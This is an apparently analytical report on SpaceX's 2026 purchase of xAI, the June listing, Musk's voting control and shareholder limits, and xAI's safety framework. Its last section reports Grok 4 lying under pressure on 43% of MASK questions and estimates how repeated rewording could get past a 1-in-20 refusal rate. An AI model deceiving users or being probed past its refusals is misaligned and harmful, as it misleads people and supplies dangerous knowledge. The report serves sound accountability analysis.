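The companies designed this structure so that shareholders who swapped their stock would owe no tax until they sold. It also kept xAI's debts and legal liabilities in a separate company. Someone who wins a lawsuit against xAI can normally collect only from xAI, not from other SpaceX assets such as Starlink's satellites. But a claimant can also sue SpaceX directly, as Baltimore did over Grok's sexualised images.

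TaxProf Blog cited a Reuters report that the structure also avoided breaching loan covenants. These were probably covenants on xAI's and X's loans, since the takeover did breach the terms of SpaceX's own credit line.

### How the companies approved the deal

xAI had one director when it approved the sale. The contract does not name that person, but Musk signed it as xAI's president and was probably the director too. SpaceX's directors approved the purchase unanimously, and its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, signed for the company.

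Shareholders also had to approve. At SpaceX, the deal needed a majority of all votes, which Musk had. At xAI, it needed a majority of all votes and a separate majority of the votes attached to preferred stock. The second requirement looks like a protection for outside investors, since they had bought preferred stock, but the share counts in the contract show how little it protected them:

| xAI preferred stock | Shares | Votes | Portion of preferred votes |
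| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series A | 750 million | 7.5 billion | 85% |
| Series B to E | 1.29 billion | 1.29 billion | 15% |

Series A carried roughly two-thirds of all xAI's votes, so its holders could have approved the sale even if every buyer of the four later series had voted no. Musk could hardly have had his majority without owning a large part of Series A.

The contract did not require approval from shareholders other than Musk at either company, and it mentions no special committee. According to TaxProf Blog, no investment bank gave an opinion that the price was fair, and corporate-law commentators had called the takeover a "fiduciary stress test", meaning that it strained the duty of loyalty because Musk controlled both sides. If a court examined the price and the process, as a Delaware court did in the SolarCity case, Musk could defend xAI's valuation by pointing to the Series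 E price, but he would have more trouble defending the process.

The merger contract barred either company from using a shareholder lawsuit over the merger as a reason to pull out. It also required disputes about the deal to be heard by a business court in Dallas, without a jury.

No shareholder suit over the takeover seems to have made the news by early December 2026, though one may have gone unreported. SpaceX's listing terms, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, send shareholder disputes to the Texas business court or to private arbitration and forbid class actions, which makes suing harder. Lawyers told Law360 that investors would certainly challenge these terms in court and that SpaceX could face an unmanageable number of separate arbitrations.

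### Was the takeover a rescue?

Critics saw the deal as a lifeline for xAI, and its spending supports them. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, the amended prospectus of June 2026, gives results for the first quarter, when the takeover closed:

| First quarter of 2026 | Starlink's segment | AI segment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $3.26 billion | $0.82 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $1.19 billion profit | $2.47 billion loss |
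| Capital spending | $1.33 billion | $7.72 billion |

The AI segment lost about $0.6 billion, excluding depreciation and share-based pay. That loss and capital spending together came to roughly $8.3 billion in three months, before interest. At that rate, the $20 billion Series E round would have lasted about seven months.

xAI was not about to run out of money in February, because it had just raised more than it asked for. But it would have needed another round of that size by late summer, and then another every seven months or so, at prices that kept earlier investors happy. SpaceX could offer it Starlink's profits, cheaper loans and the proceeds of a large share offering. The takeover also ended whatever leverage investors had from xAI's need to keep raising money.

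SpaceX's investors bore the AI segment's losses. Its quarterly loss was twice Starlink's profit, so their stake in a profitable satellite business became a stake in a company that lost money overall. TaxProf Blog pointed out that they may recover some of this through lower taxes, because a group can often deduct one business's losses from another's profits. American law restricts the use of a company's past losses after a large change of ownership, but Musk's large stakes in both companies may have kept this deal below the threshold.

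### The case for data centres in orbit

Musk justified the merger by AI's need for electricity. He said this demand "simply cannot be met with terrestrial solutions", so SpaceX would launch thousands of solar-powered satellites that work as data centres (quoted in Berg, 2026, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*).

SpaceX's prospectus expands on the case for putting computers in orbit. American electricity generation grew by 0.1% a year from 2008 to 2023 and has grown by less than 3% a year since, while data centres need far more. SpaceX says a solar panel in orbit can produce over five times as much energy as one of the same size on the ground, because the sunlight is continuous and no atmosphere blocks it. SpaceX also builds satellites and rockets, so it could put computers in orbit more cheaply than a rival that had to buy launches.

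SpaceX's plans depend on the cost of launching. The company wants Starship, its new reusable rocket, to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99%, from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram to $185 or less. Launching 100 tonnes would then cost at most $18.5 million, compared with $270 million at $2,700 per kilogram, NASA's figure for the first version of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. When SpaceX filed the prospectus, Starship had made 12 test flights and had not started delivering payloads to orbit.

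xAI's need for money in 2026 explains the timing of the takeover much better than the plan for orbital data centres does. Even if such data centres turn out to be practical, SpaceX did not have to own xAI to build them. It already sells launches to other companies and could have sold them to xAI, or rented out computing power in orbit to any AI developer. Owning xAI does guarantee SpaceX a first customer and lets one management plan the chips, satellites and models together, but those advantages are years away. Since the merger, SpaceX has spent mainly on data centres on the ground, including those for the $44 billion of leased chips.

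### The June 2026 listing

SpaceX sold its shares at $135 each. The initial sale raised $75 billion and valued the company at about $1.77 trillion, according to GovConWire's *SpaceX Raises $75B in Record Initial Public Offering*. The banks then exercised their full option to buy extra shares, which brought the total raised to about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

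AI was central to SpaceX's public offering. In its prospectus, the company estimated the market for its AI products at $26.5 trillion a year. But $22.7 trillion of that is the forecast size of the entire digital economy in 2026, most of which xAI cannot realistically capture. The other estimates, for computing infrastructure, consumer subscriptions and digital advertising, total less than $4 trillion.

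Trading began on 12 June. The shares opened at $150 and closed that day at $160.95, according to Space Foundation (2026). Google Finance showed a range of $104.83 to $225.64 over the first four months, and the broker XTB placed the low in late July. On 4 December, SpaceX was worth $1.79 trillion, according to TechSpot's *Tesla and SpaceX call off merger after failing to agree on terms* (2026). That implies roughly $132 a share if the number of shares had not changed since October.

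The last column of the table multiplies each price by 0.7165 to show what an original xAI share had become worth:

| Date | SpaceX share | Original xAI share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takeover, February (adjusted for the split) | $105.32 | $75.46 |
| Offering, 11 June | $135.00 | $96.73 |
| First day's close, 12 June | $160.95 | $115.32 |
| High, before mid-October | $225.64 | $161.67 |
| Low, late July | $104.83 | $75.11 |
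| 13 October | $156.76 | $112.32 |
| 4 December (estimate) | $132 | $94 |

At the July low, Series E investors had made no profit, and xAI staff who had taken cash in February were slightly better off than those who had kept their shares. By early December, Series E investors had gained about 25%.

Many holders probably could not sell at the best prices. Investors who buy before a listing usually promise the banks not to sell during a lock-up period, which often lasts about six months after the listing. A six-month lock-up starting on SpaceX's pricing date would end on 11 December, so a holder bound by one would have had to keep their shares through both the high and the low.

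### What the listing gave xAI's former investors

Once these investors are free to sell, they can do so far more easily than when they held xAI shares. A fund that wanted to sell its xAI shares in 2025 had to find a private buyer and agree on a price. By October 2026, traders were exchanging about 91 million SpaceX shares on an average day, more than twice Kingdom Holding's stake, so Kingdom could probably sell everything over a few weeks without moving the price much.

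Selling SpaceX shares puts less pressure on the company than refusing to fund it. When a fund sells its shares on the Nasdaq, another investor buys them and SpaceX's cash does not change. Only a large, lasting fall in the share price would hurt SpaceX, by making it more expensive to raise money or pay staff in stock.

As a listed company, SpaceX must also publish quarterly results and audited annual accounts. Its first quarterly report after listing showed a loss of $541 million on revenue of $7.8 billion, according to Fortune (2026). XTB put capital spending for the quarter at $18.4 billion. At that rate, the money from the offering would last less than 14 months, so SpaceX may need to raise more money from investors before long. The accounts give shareholders a much better view of what AI costs, but they don't cover how Grok performs in safety tests.

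### The failed merger with Tesla

In October 2026, SpaceX and Tesla each set up a special committee. Neither SpaceX nor xAI is known to have done so in February. SpaceX said its committee would evaluate a combination, while Tesla spoke more cautiously of "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Musk, who favoured a merger, stayed out of the negotiations.

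The merger talks between SpaceX and Tesla failed, and both committees dissolved. On 7 December, SpaceX reported that the companies could not agree on "price and other terms", and Tesla also cited valuation, according to Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026). Less than a week earlier, Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, had said that the boards were making good progress.

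Tesla's shareholders probably wanted a premium of about 20%, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX* (Landymore, 2026). Dan Ives, an analyst who had expected a deal, thought Tesla's committee needed more than $475 a share and that SpaceX would not offer that much. *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Tesla's shares fell by more than 11% on the morning of the announcement.

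| | SpaceX and xAI | SpaceX and Tesla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval or negotiation | xAI's sole director and SpaceX's board | Five directors on two committees |
| Musk's votes at the company SpaceX wanted | A majority | About 20% |
| Could other shareholders there have blocked it? | No | Yes |
| Outcome | Completed two days after signing | Abandoned after seven weeks |

The need for a shareholder vote strengthened the position of Tesla's committee. The merger needed votes from a majority of all Tesla shares, so shares that were not voted would have counted against it. Musk's 20% would have left him 30 points short. If three-quarters of the other shares had been voted, he would have needed half of those votes. He had called the vote "quite a high hurdle". Shareholders would probably have rejected a low price, so Tesla's directors could refuse one without having to defy Musk on principle.

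SpaceX's directors may have been protecting Musk's money when they seemed to stand up to him too. He has over 80% of the votes at SpaceX, but he owns only about 45% of the company, along with about 20% of Tesla. If SpaceX had overpaid for Tesla by $100 billion, he would have lost $45 billion as a SpaceX shareholder and gained $20 billion as a Tesla shareholder. He might have accepted that net loss for firmer control of Tesla, but a committee that refused to overpay was not clearly acting against his interests.

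The evidence for independence is therefore better at Tesla, but it covers only deals that require a shareholder vote. Tesla's board didn't need one to invest in xAI in January, and went ahead without shareholders' endorsement. Releasing an AI model doesn't require a shareholder vote at Tesla or SpaceX.

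## How Musk controls the company

Musk held most of the votes at xAI until February 2026, and he now holds most of the votes at its owner, SpaceX. SpaceX's charter and bylaws, together with recent Texas laws, also make it hard for other shareholders to remove him, put a question to a vote or sue him.

### xAI as a private company

No published document seems to give Musk's exact stake in xAI. According to SpaceX, he was a stockholder, director and officer of xAI. The other evidence is only enough to set rough limits on the size of his stake.

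Series A shares carried about two-thirds of xAI's votes, so even if Musk owned every other share, he would have needed at least a quarter of the Series A to hold a majority.

Musk's share of xAI's value was probably much smaller than his share of the votes. In May 2026 he and his trusts held 849 million Class A shares in SpaceX, worth $89 billion at the takeover price, or 36% of the $250 billion that SpaceX paid for xAI. If he received Class A stock for his xAI shares, as Tesla and Kingdom Holding did, and sold none of it, he owned at most 36% of xAI, and less if he already held some of the 849 million shares before the takeover.

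xAI's board had a single director when it approved the sale to SpaceX, and little else about the board is public. With only one director, an investor who wanted more testing before a launch had no one else on the board to persuade.

xAI reportedly started out as a benefit corporation under Nevada law and gave up that status in 2024. A benefit corporation is a for-profit company that also commits itself to a public benefit. Its directors must consider how their decisions affect employees, customers, society and the environment, and it must report on its progress. This is a loose commitment, because directors decide how much weight each group gets and outsiders generally can't sue to enforce it. Nevada also lets the directors of ordinary companies consider such interests. After 2024 xAI could still have delayed a model for the public's sake, but it no longer had a duty to take the public into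 account.

### Counting Musk's votes at SpaceX

SpaceX's ownership table for 1 May 2026 puts Musk's holding at 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B. The Class B figure counts 350 million shares that he could buy by exercising options. In billions of votes:

Musk: 0.85 + (10 × 5.57) = 56.5

All shareholders: 6.93 + (10 × 5.95) = 66.5

56.5 ÷ 66.5 = 85%

Other published figures range from 79% to 84%. They differ mainly in which shares they include:

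| Musk's votes | Time | Option shares (350 million) | Unvested shares (1.3 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85.1% | Before the offering | Counted | Counted |
| 84.4% | After the offering | Counted | Counted |
| 82.3% | After the offering, with the banks' extra shares | Left out | Counted |
| 79% | Before the offering, in press reports | Left out | Apparently left out |

SpaceX also used share counts from two different dates, which explains part of the gap between the second and third rows. The third row best describes the position just after the listing, because the banks bought all the extra shares they could.

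The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) gave the 79% figure in April, a month before SpaceX made its filing public, and said Musk owned about 42% of the company. Tully (2026), in *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company*, repeated both numbers in May. Neither article explains how the numbers were calculated, but they nearly match the share counts for 31 March if 1.3 billion shares that Musk has not yet earned are left out. He would then have 40.0 billion of 50.8 billion votes, or 78.8%, and 42.5% of the shares. Musk can already vote the unearned shares, so the higher figures, which include them, measure his control better.

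In August, The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* reported that Musk had disclosed 6.42 billion shares, a 48.4% stake, and had held over 82% of the votes since the listing. The stake includes his options and unvested shares. Based on the prospectus's share counts, he owned about 46% excluding the options and about 40% excluding both.

#### Votes on shares he may never own

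The unvested shares come from two awards. Musk earns 1 billion of them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market-value targets and establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. The other 302 million depend on more market-value targets and on data centres away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. He must still be working for SpaceX when its board certifies each achievement.

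These shares carry 13 billion votes, about a fifth of the total. All the Class A shares combined, including those the public bought in June, carry about 7.5 billion. Musk would still have around 78% of the votes without the awards, so the awards mostly let him sell more of his other stock without losing his majority.

### How few shares he needs

Class B holders elect 51% of SpaceX's directors, rounded up to a whole number, which is currently five of the eight. A majority of Class B shares is enough to fill all five seats. After the offering, that majority was just over 2.85 billion shares, or about 22% of the company.

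Musk could keep this power with far fewer shares. A Class B share normally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, so each sale by Musk would shrink the class as well as his holding. Other people held about 477 million Class B shares at the end of March. If they kept them all, Musk would need only slightly more than 477 million to hold a majority of the class.

| To keep | Musk would need | Portion of all SpaceX shares |
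| --- | --- | --- |
| Five of the eight board seats | Just over 477 million Class B shares | 3.6% |
| A majority of all votes | About 1.43 billion Class B shares, plus his current Class A shares | 17% |

Below 17%, other shareholders could combine to fill the remaining three seats, but Musk would still choose the majority of the board.

Musk can transfer Class B shares to family members, certain trusts and some charities without triggering the conversion, and the recipients keep ten votes a share. SpaceX can issue new Class B stock only to him, his family and certain related entities. Unlike some companies, SpaceX describes no date on which the founder's extra votes expire. Class B holders elect most of the board for as long as any Class B share exists, so control could pass to Musk's heirs.

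SpaceX could also raise cash or pay for an acquisition without reducing Musk's share of the vote, because its charter authorises 10 billion Class C shares, which have no votes. The board can create preferred stock and set its voting rights without asking shareholders.

### Removing Musk

At most companies the board can dismiss the chief executive, but at SpaceX only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. The seven other directors could not force him out, even if they all agreed, unless he voted for his own removal or had already given up most of his Class B stock.

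Musk can also approve most shareholder resolutions alone, without a meeting, because the charter lets shareholders act by written consent if those who sign hold enough votes to pass the measure. As chairman and chief executive, he can call a special meeting. Other shareholders need at least 50% of the shares to call one, or the highest threshold Texas law permits. They must also give the company advance notice before raising business at a meeting, which Musk does not have to do.

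Class B shareholders must separately approve certain mergers and any change to their own rights. Class A shareholders have no equivalent right, and SpaceX's charter opts out of most of the separate class votes that Texas law would otherwise give them, including votes on creating a new class of stock that ranks ahead of theirs.

Musk's importance to the business also protects him. SpaceX told investors that it depends heavily on him and might not be able to find a suitable successor. Even directors with the power to dismiss him would have to consider how his departure would affect the share price and the staff.

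### The board

The table uses the biographies in SpaceX's prospectus and lists the directors it expected to have after the offering.

| Director | Elected by | Background and ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk | Class B | Chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer |
| Gwynne Shotwell | Class B | SpaceX's president and chief operating officer |
| Antonio Gracias | Class B | Head of Valor; Tesla director from 2007 to 2021; joined the boards of Musk's Neuralink and The Boring Company in May 2026 |
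| Donald Harrison | Class B | Google executive |
| Luke Nosek | Class B | Venture investor; co-founder of PayPal; SpaceX director since 2008 |
| Ira Ehrenpreis | All shareholders | Venture investor; current Tesla director |
| Randy Glein | All shareholders | Venture investor at DFJ Growth |
| Steve Jurvetson | All shareholders | Venture investor; Tesla director from 2009 to 2020 |

With over 80% of all votes, Musk can currently choose the last three directors as well as the first five.

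SpaceX considers five of its eight directors independent: Ehrenpreis, Glein, Harrison, Jurvetson and Nosek. That gives it an independent majority, which a controlled company is not required to have. In judging independence, SpaceX considered each director's ties to the company and the stock held by them and their funds. This does not show that a director would oppose Musk. Of the seven other directors, three have sat on Tesla's board, and five run or helped to found investment firms, which may, like Valor, hope to invest in his next company.

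There is some reason to think these directors can act as a check on Musk. They received no pay for board service in 2025, so they had no fees to lose by disagreeing with him, and some have a lot of money at stake. Nosek's 33 million shares were worth about $4.5 billion at the offering price, so a decision that seriously harmed SpaceX would cost him far more than a typical outside director. Shotwell's position is different because Musk has been mainly responsible for setting other executives' pay, although the board approved their stock awards.

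Two of them also have experience with AI companies. Nosek sat on DeepMind's board before Google bought it, and Harrison works for Google, whose Gemini models compete with xAI's. Harrison may understand the business better than most of his colleagues, but SpaceX might have to keep him out of discussions about unreleased models.

#### Who reviews Musk's deals

Even a controlled company must have an audit committee made up entirely of independent members. SpaceX expected its committee to start with only two members, Glein and Jurvetson, and to add a third within a year of the listing.

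SpaceX's audit committee, like Tesla's, reviews deals worth more than $120,000 between the company and its directors, executives or large shareholders. Members with a personal interest in a deal cannot vote on it. SpaceX's policy on these deals approves some arrangements in advance, including executives' pay. The company adopted the policy in connection with the offering, after it had bought xAI.

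### Putting a question to a vote

The federal rule adopted in 2020 let a shareholder submit a proposal with as little as $2,000 of stock, if they had held it for three years. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies set much stricter conditions, and SpaceX has adopted them. According to the risk section of its 1 June prospectus, a shareholder or group must:

- own at least 3% of the voting shares
- have owned them for six months before the meeting, and keep them until it ends
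- ask for support from holders of at least 67% of the votes

Director nominations and some procedural motions are exempt. At the offering price, a 3% stake in SpaceX cost about $53 billion. Tully estimated $45 billion for the same threshold, based on a lower valuation.

SpaceX has described the ownership condition in two ways, though. According to the summary of the charter and bylaws in its 3 June prospectus, a shareholder needs either $1 million of stock or 3%. Almost any pension fund could meet the $1 million threshold, but hardly any investor could reach 3%. Anyone planning a proposal would need to check the final bylaws.

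Nobody can meet the 67% condition without asking Musk, because all other shareholders together have less than 18% of the votes. The condition requires only that the proposer ask, not that anyone agree. Under the prospectus's wording, sending the request to Musk alone would seem to be enough, since he holds more than 67% of the votes himself, and he could then vote the proposal down.

### Suing the directors

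The same 3% threshold applies to derivative suits. Here the prospectus gives no $1 million alternative.

At least two shareholders besides Musk appear to own enough stock to bring a case against him, though Tully thought that probably only Musk would own enough. Benzinga's *SpaceX Stock Jumps After Multibillion-Dollar Stakes Revealed* (2026) reported that Google's parent, Alphabet, held about 551 million shares, or 4.2% of the company. Valor's entities held 3.8% in May. Neither is likely to sue, because each has a senior executive on the board it would be suing.

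Shareholders can also pool their stock to reach 3%. Benzinga put Nvidia's holding at nearly 123 million shares. That is about six times what $2 billion would have bought at xAI's Series E price, so Nvidia must have invested more than $2 billion or bought a lot of stock in earlier, cheaper rounds. Nvidia, Sequoia, Humain, Kingdom Holding and Prince Alwaleed would together hold slightly more than 3%, but all five would have to agree to sue Musk, whose companies have made them a lot of money.

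#### Where a case goes

Shareholders who want compensation for their own losses do not need 3%, but they must still follow SpaceX's rules on where and how to sue. The bylaws set this order:

1. The shareholder goes to the Texas Business Court, in its Houston division.
2. If another court finally refuses to transfer a case there, the dispute goes to private arbitration in Houston.
3. If a court rules that the shareholder cannot be made to arbitrate, the case goes to the federal court in Houston.
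4. If that court has no jurisdiction, the case goes to a state district court in Harris County, which includes Houston.

At every stage, shareholders give up the right to a jury, and they cannot sue as a class unless SpaceX chooses to combine their cases. If 200,000 people each lost $1,000 because a company published something false, their losses would total $200 million, and a law firm might take their combined case for a percentage of the proceeds. Almost none of them could afford to sue alone over $1,000. SpaceX warned investors that a small claim could cost more than they might recover.

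If the courts uphold SpaceX's bylaws, its shareholders will not be able to bring a class action before a jury, as investors who sold Twitter stock in 2022 did against Musk. On 20 March 2026, a federal jury in California found in that case that Musk had broken securities law with two statements in May 2022, while he was trying to buy Twitter. The jury sided with him on a third statement and on an accusation of a wider scheme to defraud. He has asked the judge to overturn the findings against him.

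Under the June prospectus, arbitration is only a fallback for shareholder claims, although Tully wrote that all of them must go to arbitration. SpaceX's bylaws also allow the Texas Business Court to review an award for serious legal errors, which is more than Texas law normally provides. Adam Moskowitz, a class-action lawyer, had told Tully otherwise, saying that arbitration removes any review by an appeal court. He may still be right that arbitrators overwhelmingly favour companies.

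The arbitration rules also make it harder for shareholders to pressure SpaceX by filing many similar claims. If they file more than three within three years, all but the first must wait until that one ends. The parties must file related court papers under seal wherever the law permits, so later claimants may learn little from the first case.

#### What a shareholder would have to prove

Texas law presumes that directors and officers of a listed company acted in good faith, with adequate information and in the company's interests. To win a lawsuit against them, a shareholder must rebut at least one of those presumptions and prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers.

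The same test applies when a director has a personal interest in the deal. It favours directors much more than the fairness test in the SolarCity case did. A SpaceX shareholder who could show only that the company had overpaid another Musk business would probably lose in Texas. At the start of such a deal, SpaceX can also ask a court to rule that the directors reviewing it are independent. A shareholder would need new facts to dispute that ruling later.

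SpaceX's charter gives up the company's claim to many business opportunities that come to its directors. The main exception is an opportunity offered to a director solely because of their role at SpaceX. The charter also lets Musk and his other companies compete with SpaceX. If Musk started another AI company, SpaceX's shareholders would have a much weaker claim than the one Tesla's shareholders are bringing over xAI.

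### What courts have decided so far

Courts have barely tested these rules. According to SpaceX, a federal district court has found a similar 3% threshold for derivative suits enforceable at another Texas company. That ruling doesn't bind other courts, and SpaceX accepts that further challenges are possible. The dispute over whether the threshold applies to older Tesla cases is separate, because those shareholders sued before Texas passed the law.

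Nobody had challenged the shareholder-proposal law in court when SpaceX filed its prospectus in June. SpaceX did not seriously doubt that the law was enforceable, but expected a challenge eventually.

The weakest part of the arrangement is probably how it handles securities claims. Under federal law, only federal courts can hear suits under the Securities Exchange Act, the main statute against misleading investors in traded shares. SpaceX argues that earlier rulings allow other courts or arbitrators to hear such claims as long as investors keep their underlying rights, but it calls the law "unsettled". It included the third and fourth steps in its list in case judges reject the first two. Law360 called the whole arrangement "novel and untested".

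### The objections from pension funds

The most prominent critics were public pension funds. On 13 May 2026, officials responsible for New York State's, New York City's and California's funds wrote to Musk, Shotwell and SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen. In *Letter to SpaceX re*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026) said their funds held more than $1 trillion for public workers and pensioners. Buying 3% of SpaceX would have taken about 5% of that money.

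They objected to Musk's extra votes, the rule on removing him, the controlled-company exemptions, mandatory arbitration, and the limits on proposals and derivative suits. In a passage Tully quotes, they called it the "most management-favorable governance structure" ever brought to American markets at such a scale. They wanted one vote per share and different people as chairman and chief executive, according to LongPort's *Elon Musk Accused Of Building 'Most Management-Favorable' IPO Structure At SpaceX*.

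The officials relied on press reports because SpaceX had not yet published its filing. The filing came out a week later and contained every provision they had criticised, according to Tully. Joseph Lucoski, a securities lawyer, told Tully that exchanges and regulators would never have accepted such terms from a smaller company.

SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds linked to trade unions, made similar complaints. It objected to Musk's voting power, arbitration and the ownership requirement for shareholder proposals, according to Board Stewardship's *Activist Shareholder Group Raises Governance Concerns Over SpaceX*. *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance* (Barbarino, 2026) reported that the group also thought the shares were overpriced. The group owned no SpaceX stock, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI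 Omissions*. In May it had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to check the accuracy of SpaceX's financial disclosures.

Another letter came on 11 June, the day SpaceX priced its shares, which was too late to influence the terms. The Maryland Comptroller's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers* (2026) describes it as a joint appeal about voting rights, shareholder protections and the board's independence, led by the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large funds. SpaceX sold every share it offered, so the critics did not deter enough buyers to make it reconsider.

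### The case for founder control

Founders who keep control can spend money for years on a project that other shareholders would stop. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, cites Warren Buffett and the founders of Alphabet as examples of people who used similar voting power to fund bets that took a decade to pay off. Tian adds that such power has also kept failing managers in place in many cases.

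Examples like these can't settle the argument, because people remember the founders who succeeded. Musk's own record is mixed. SpaceX built its reusable rockets and Starlink while he controlled it, and both took years of heavy spending. He also had full control at Twitter, where revenue fell by about half between 2021 and 2024.

A second argument is that Musk has more to lose than anyone else. If SpaceX loses $100 billion of its value, he loses more than $40 billion, so he has a strong reason to protect the company's value. But this argument justifies only the votes that come with his own money. The awards tied to Mars and to data centres in space gave him another 13 billion votes on shares that may never be his.

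SpaceX argues more narrowly that its defences discourage low takeover bids and force a would-be buyer to negotiate with the board, which could lead to better terms. This may be true, but Musk could already use his majority to block any bid he disliked. The argument also does little to justify the limits on lawsuits, which protect directors from shareholders rather than from a hostile buyer. SpaceX defends those limits by arguing that a single set of courts would apply Texas law more consistently.

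Defenders can also point out that nobody has to buy the shares, and that SpaceX published the terms three weeks before pricing the shares it sold in June. xAI's investors had less choice, since they received their SpaceX shares in a merger they could not block. The new limits on proposals and lawsuits took effect four months after that merger, when SpaceX listed.

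## xAI's record on safety and model releases

An investor who wanted to press Musk about safety could cite specific evidence. In July 2025, the same month Grok praised Hitler, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety results. The first class action over Grok's sexualised images reached court in January 2026. xAI has also rewritten its rules for testing and releasing models three times, and the latest version contains no numerical limits.

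### The safety framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers promised to disclose what their models could do and how they had assessed the risks (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Many developers set out such assessments in a safety framework, which contains their rules for testing models and limiting severe risks.

xAI (2025) published a draft of its framework in February 2025. It dealt with malicious use, such as someone using Grok to help make a weapon, and with loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model. xAI planned to update the draft within three months. The finished version, from xAI (2025), carries a date six months later, 20 August.

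xAI (2025) next revised the framework on 30 December 2025 to comply with California's new law on advanced AI. The next and current version took effect on 30 June 2026 and draws its terms and risk categories from a code of practice under the EU's AI Act (xAI, 2026).

| Version | Models covered | Numerical limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 draft | Future models not yet in development | Examples only |
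| August 2025 | Grok models in general | Two |
| December 2025 | Grok models in general | The same two |
| June 2026 | Grok and other frontier models | None |

#### What the limits allowed

In the draft, xAI gave examples of how high Grok might score on tests of dangerous knowledge before its safeguards counted as inadequate. xAI later published Grok 4's scores on most of the same tests in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025):

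| Test | Draft's example limit | Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical virology (VCT) | 15% | 60% to 71% |
| Finding errors in biology lab instructions (BioLP-bench) | 20% | 44% to 47% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 65% | 87% to 88% |
| Hazardous cyber knowledge (WMDP-Cyber) | 50% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 30% | 43% |
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | Under 50% | 43% |

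Grok 4 exceeded every example limit in xAI's draft safety policy except the one on lying. Its virology score was about three times the human expert score of 22.1%. But xAI never adopted these limits, and it tested Grok's knowledge with safeguards switched off. The draft was unclear about whether the limits would apply with safeguards on or off. It also did not cover Grok 4, which had been in training since about September 2024.

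In August xAI stopped trying to limit what a model knows and limited what it answers instead. Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. This is a reasonable approach, since medical researchers need a model that understands viruses. It does mean that safety depends almost entirely on refusals and filters. Suppose a would-be attacker asks 20 differently worded questions, each with an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting through. The chance of at least one answer is:

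1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Real attempts are not independent, because a good filter blocks a topic however someone words the question. Still, an average of 1 in 20 is a poor measure of what a persistent user could get.

xAI's other limit, a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, was much looser. MASK uses a neutral question to find out what a model believes, then repeats the question in a situation that rewards lying. Grok 4 passed, although it contradicted its own beliefs on 43% of the questions even with instructions to be honest.

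xAI also weakened its emergency commitments between the draft and the August version. In the draft, it "would" notify the police immediately of an imminent threat and "would" shut down a system that made a catastrophe materially more likely. From August it "may" do these things.

The June 2026 framework is stricter in one respect, because it requires xAI to assess a model before releasing it to the public and allows the release only if xAI judges the risks acceptable. The framework refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" but does not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell what test score would be too high. Six weeks later, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 was below the framework's thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. The model had scored 67.4% on the virology test, more than four times the draft's example limit.

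#### Who decides on a release

No version of the framework names the person or committee that approves a release. xAI makes employees called "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks and watching for incidents, but does not give them a veto. Under the June 2026 version, xAI bases the final decision on an overall judgment of the evidence. The 2025 versions also allowed xAI to release a model that did badly on a safety test if the company expected the benefits to outweigh the risk.

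Musk can therefore probably overrule anyone at xAI who wants to delay a model. An investor could ask him to name a decision-maker and publish the thresholds. This would take xAI little effort and would let outsiders see when it broke its own rules.

### Model cards

Grok 4 launched without a model card (also called a system card), a document in which a developer reports a model's test results, risks and safeguards. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety who advised xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". He wanted to know which tests xAI had run and whether they showed a need for more safeguards.

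xAI last updated the Grok 4 card on 20 August. Because Nolan found no card on 17 July, xAI published it between those dates or on 20 August itself. The criticism came first, though that does not prove it was the reason.

In the delayed model card, xAI described Grok 4's expert-level biology as its area of highest concern and said it had added filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons. It did not report whether those filters were running on launch day. If they were not, the public had access to an expert-level virology assistant with weaker safeguards, and neither the public nor xAI's outside investors had published test results from which to learn of the risk.

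xAI's practice since then has been better but uneven:

| Model | Model card |
| --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | None at launch in July 2025; last updated 20 August |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 |
| Grok 4.5 | Reportedly none at launch in July 2026; xAI has published one |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026, the day of launch |
| Grok 4.7 | None linked in the launch announcement of 21 September 2026 |

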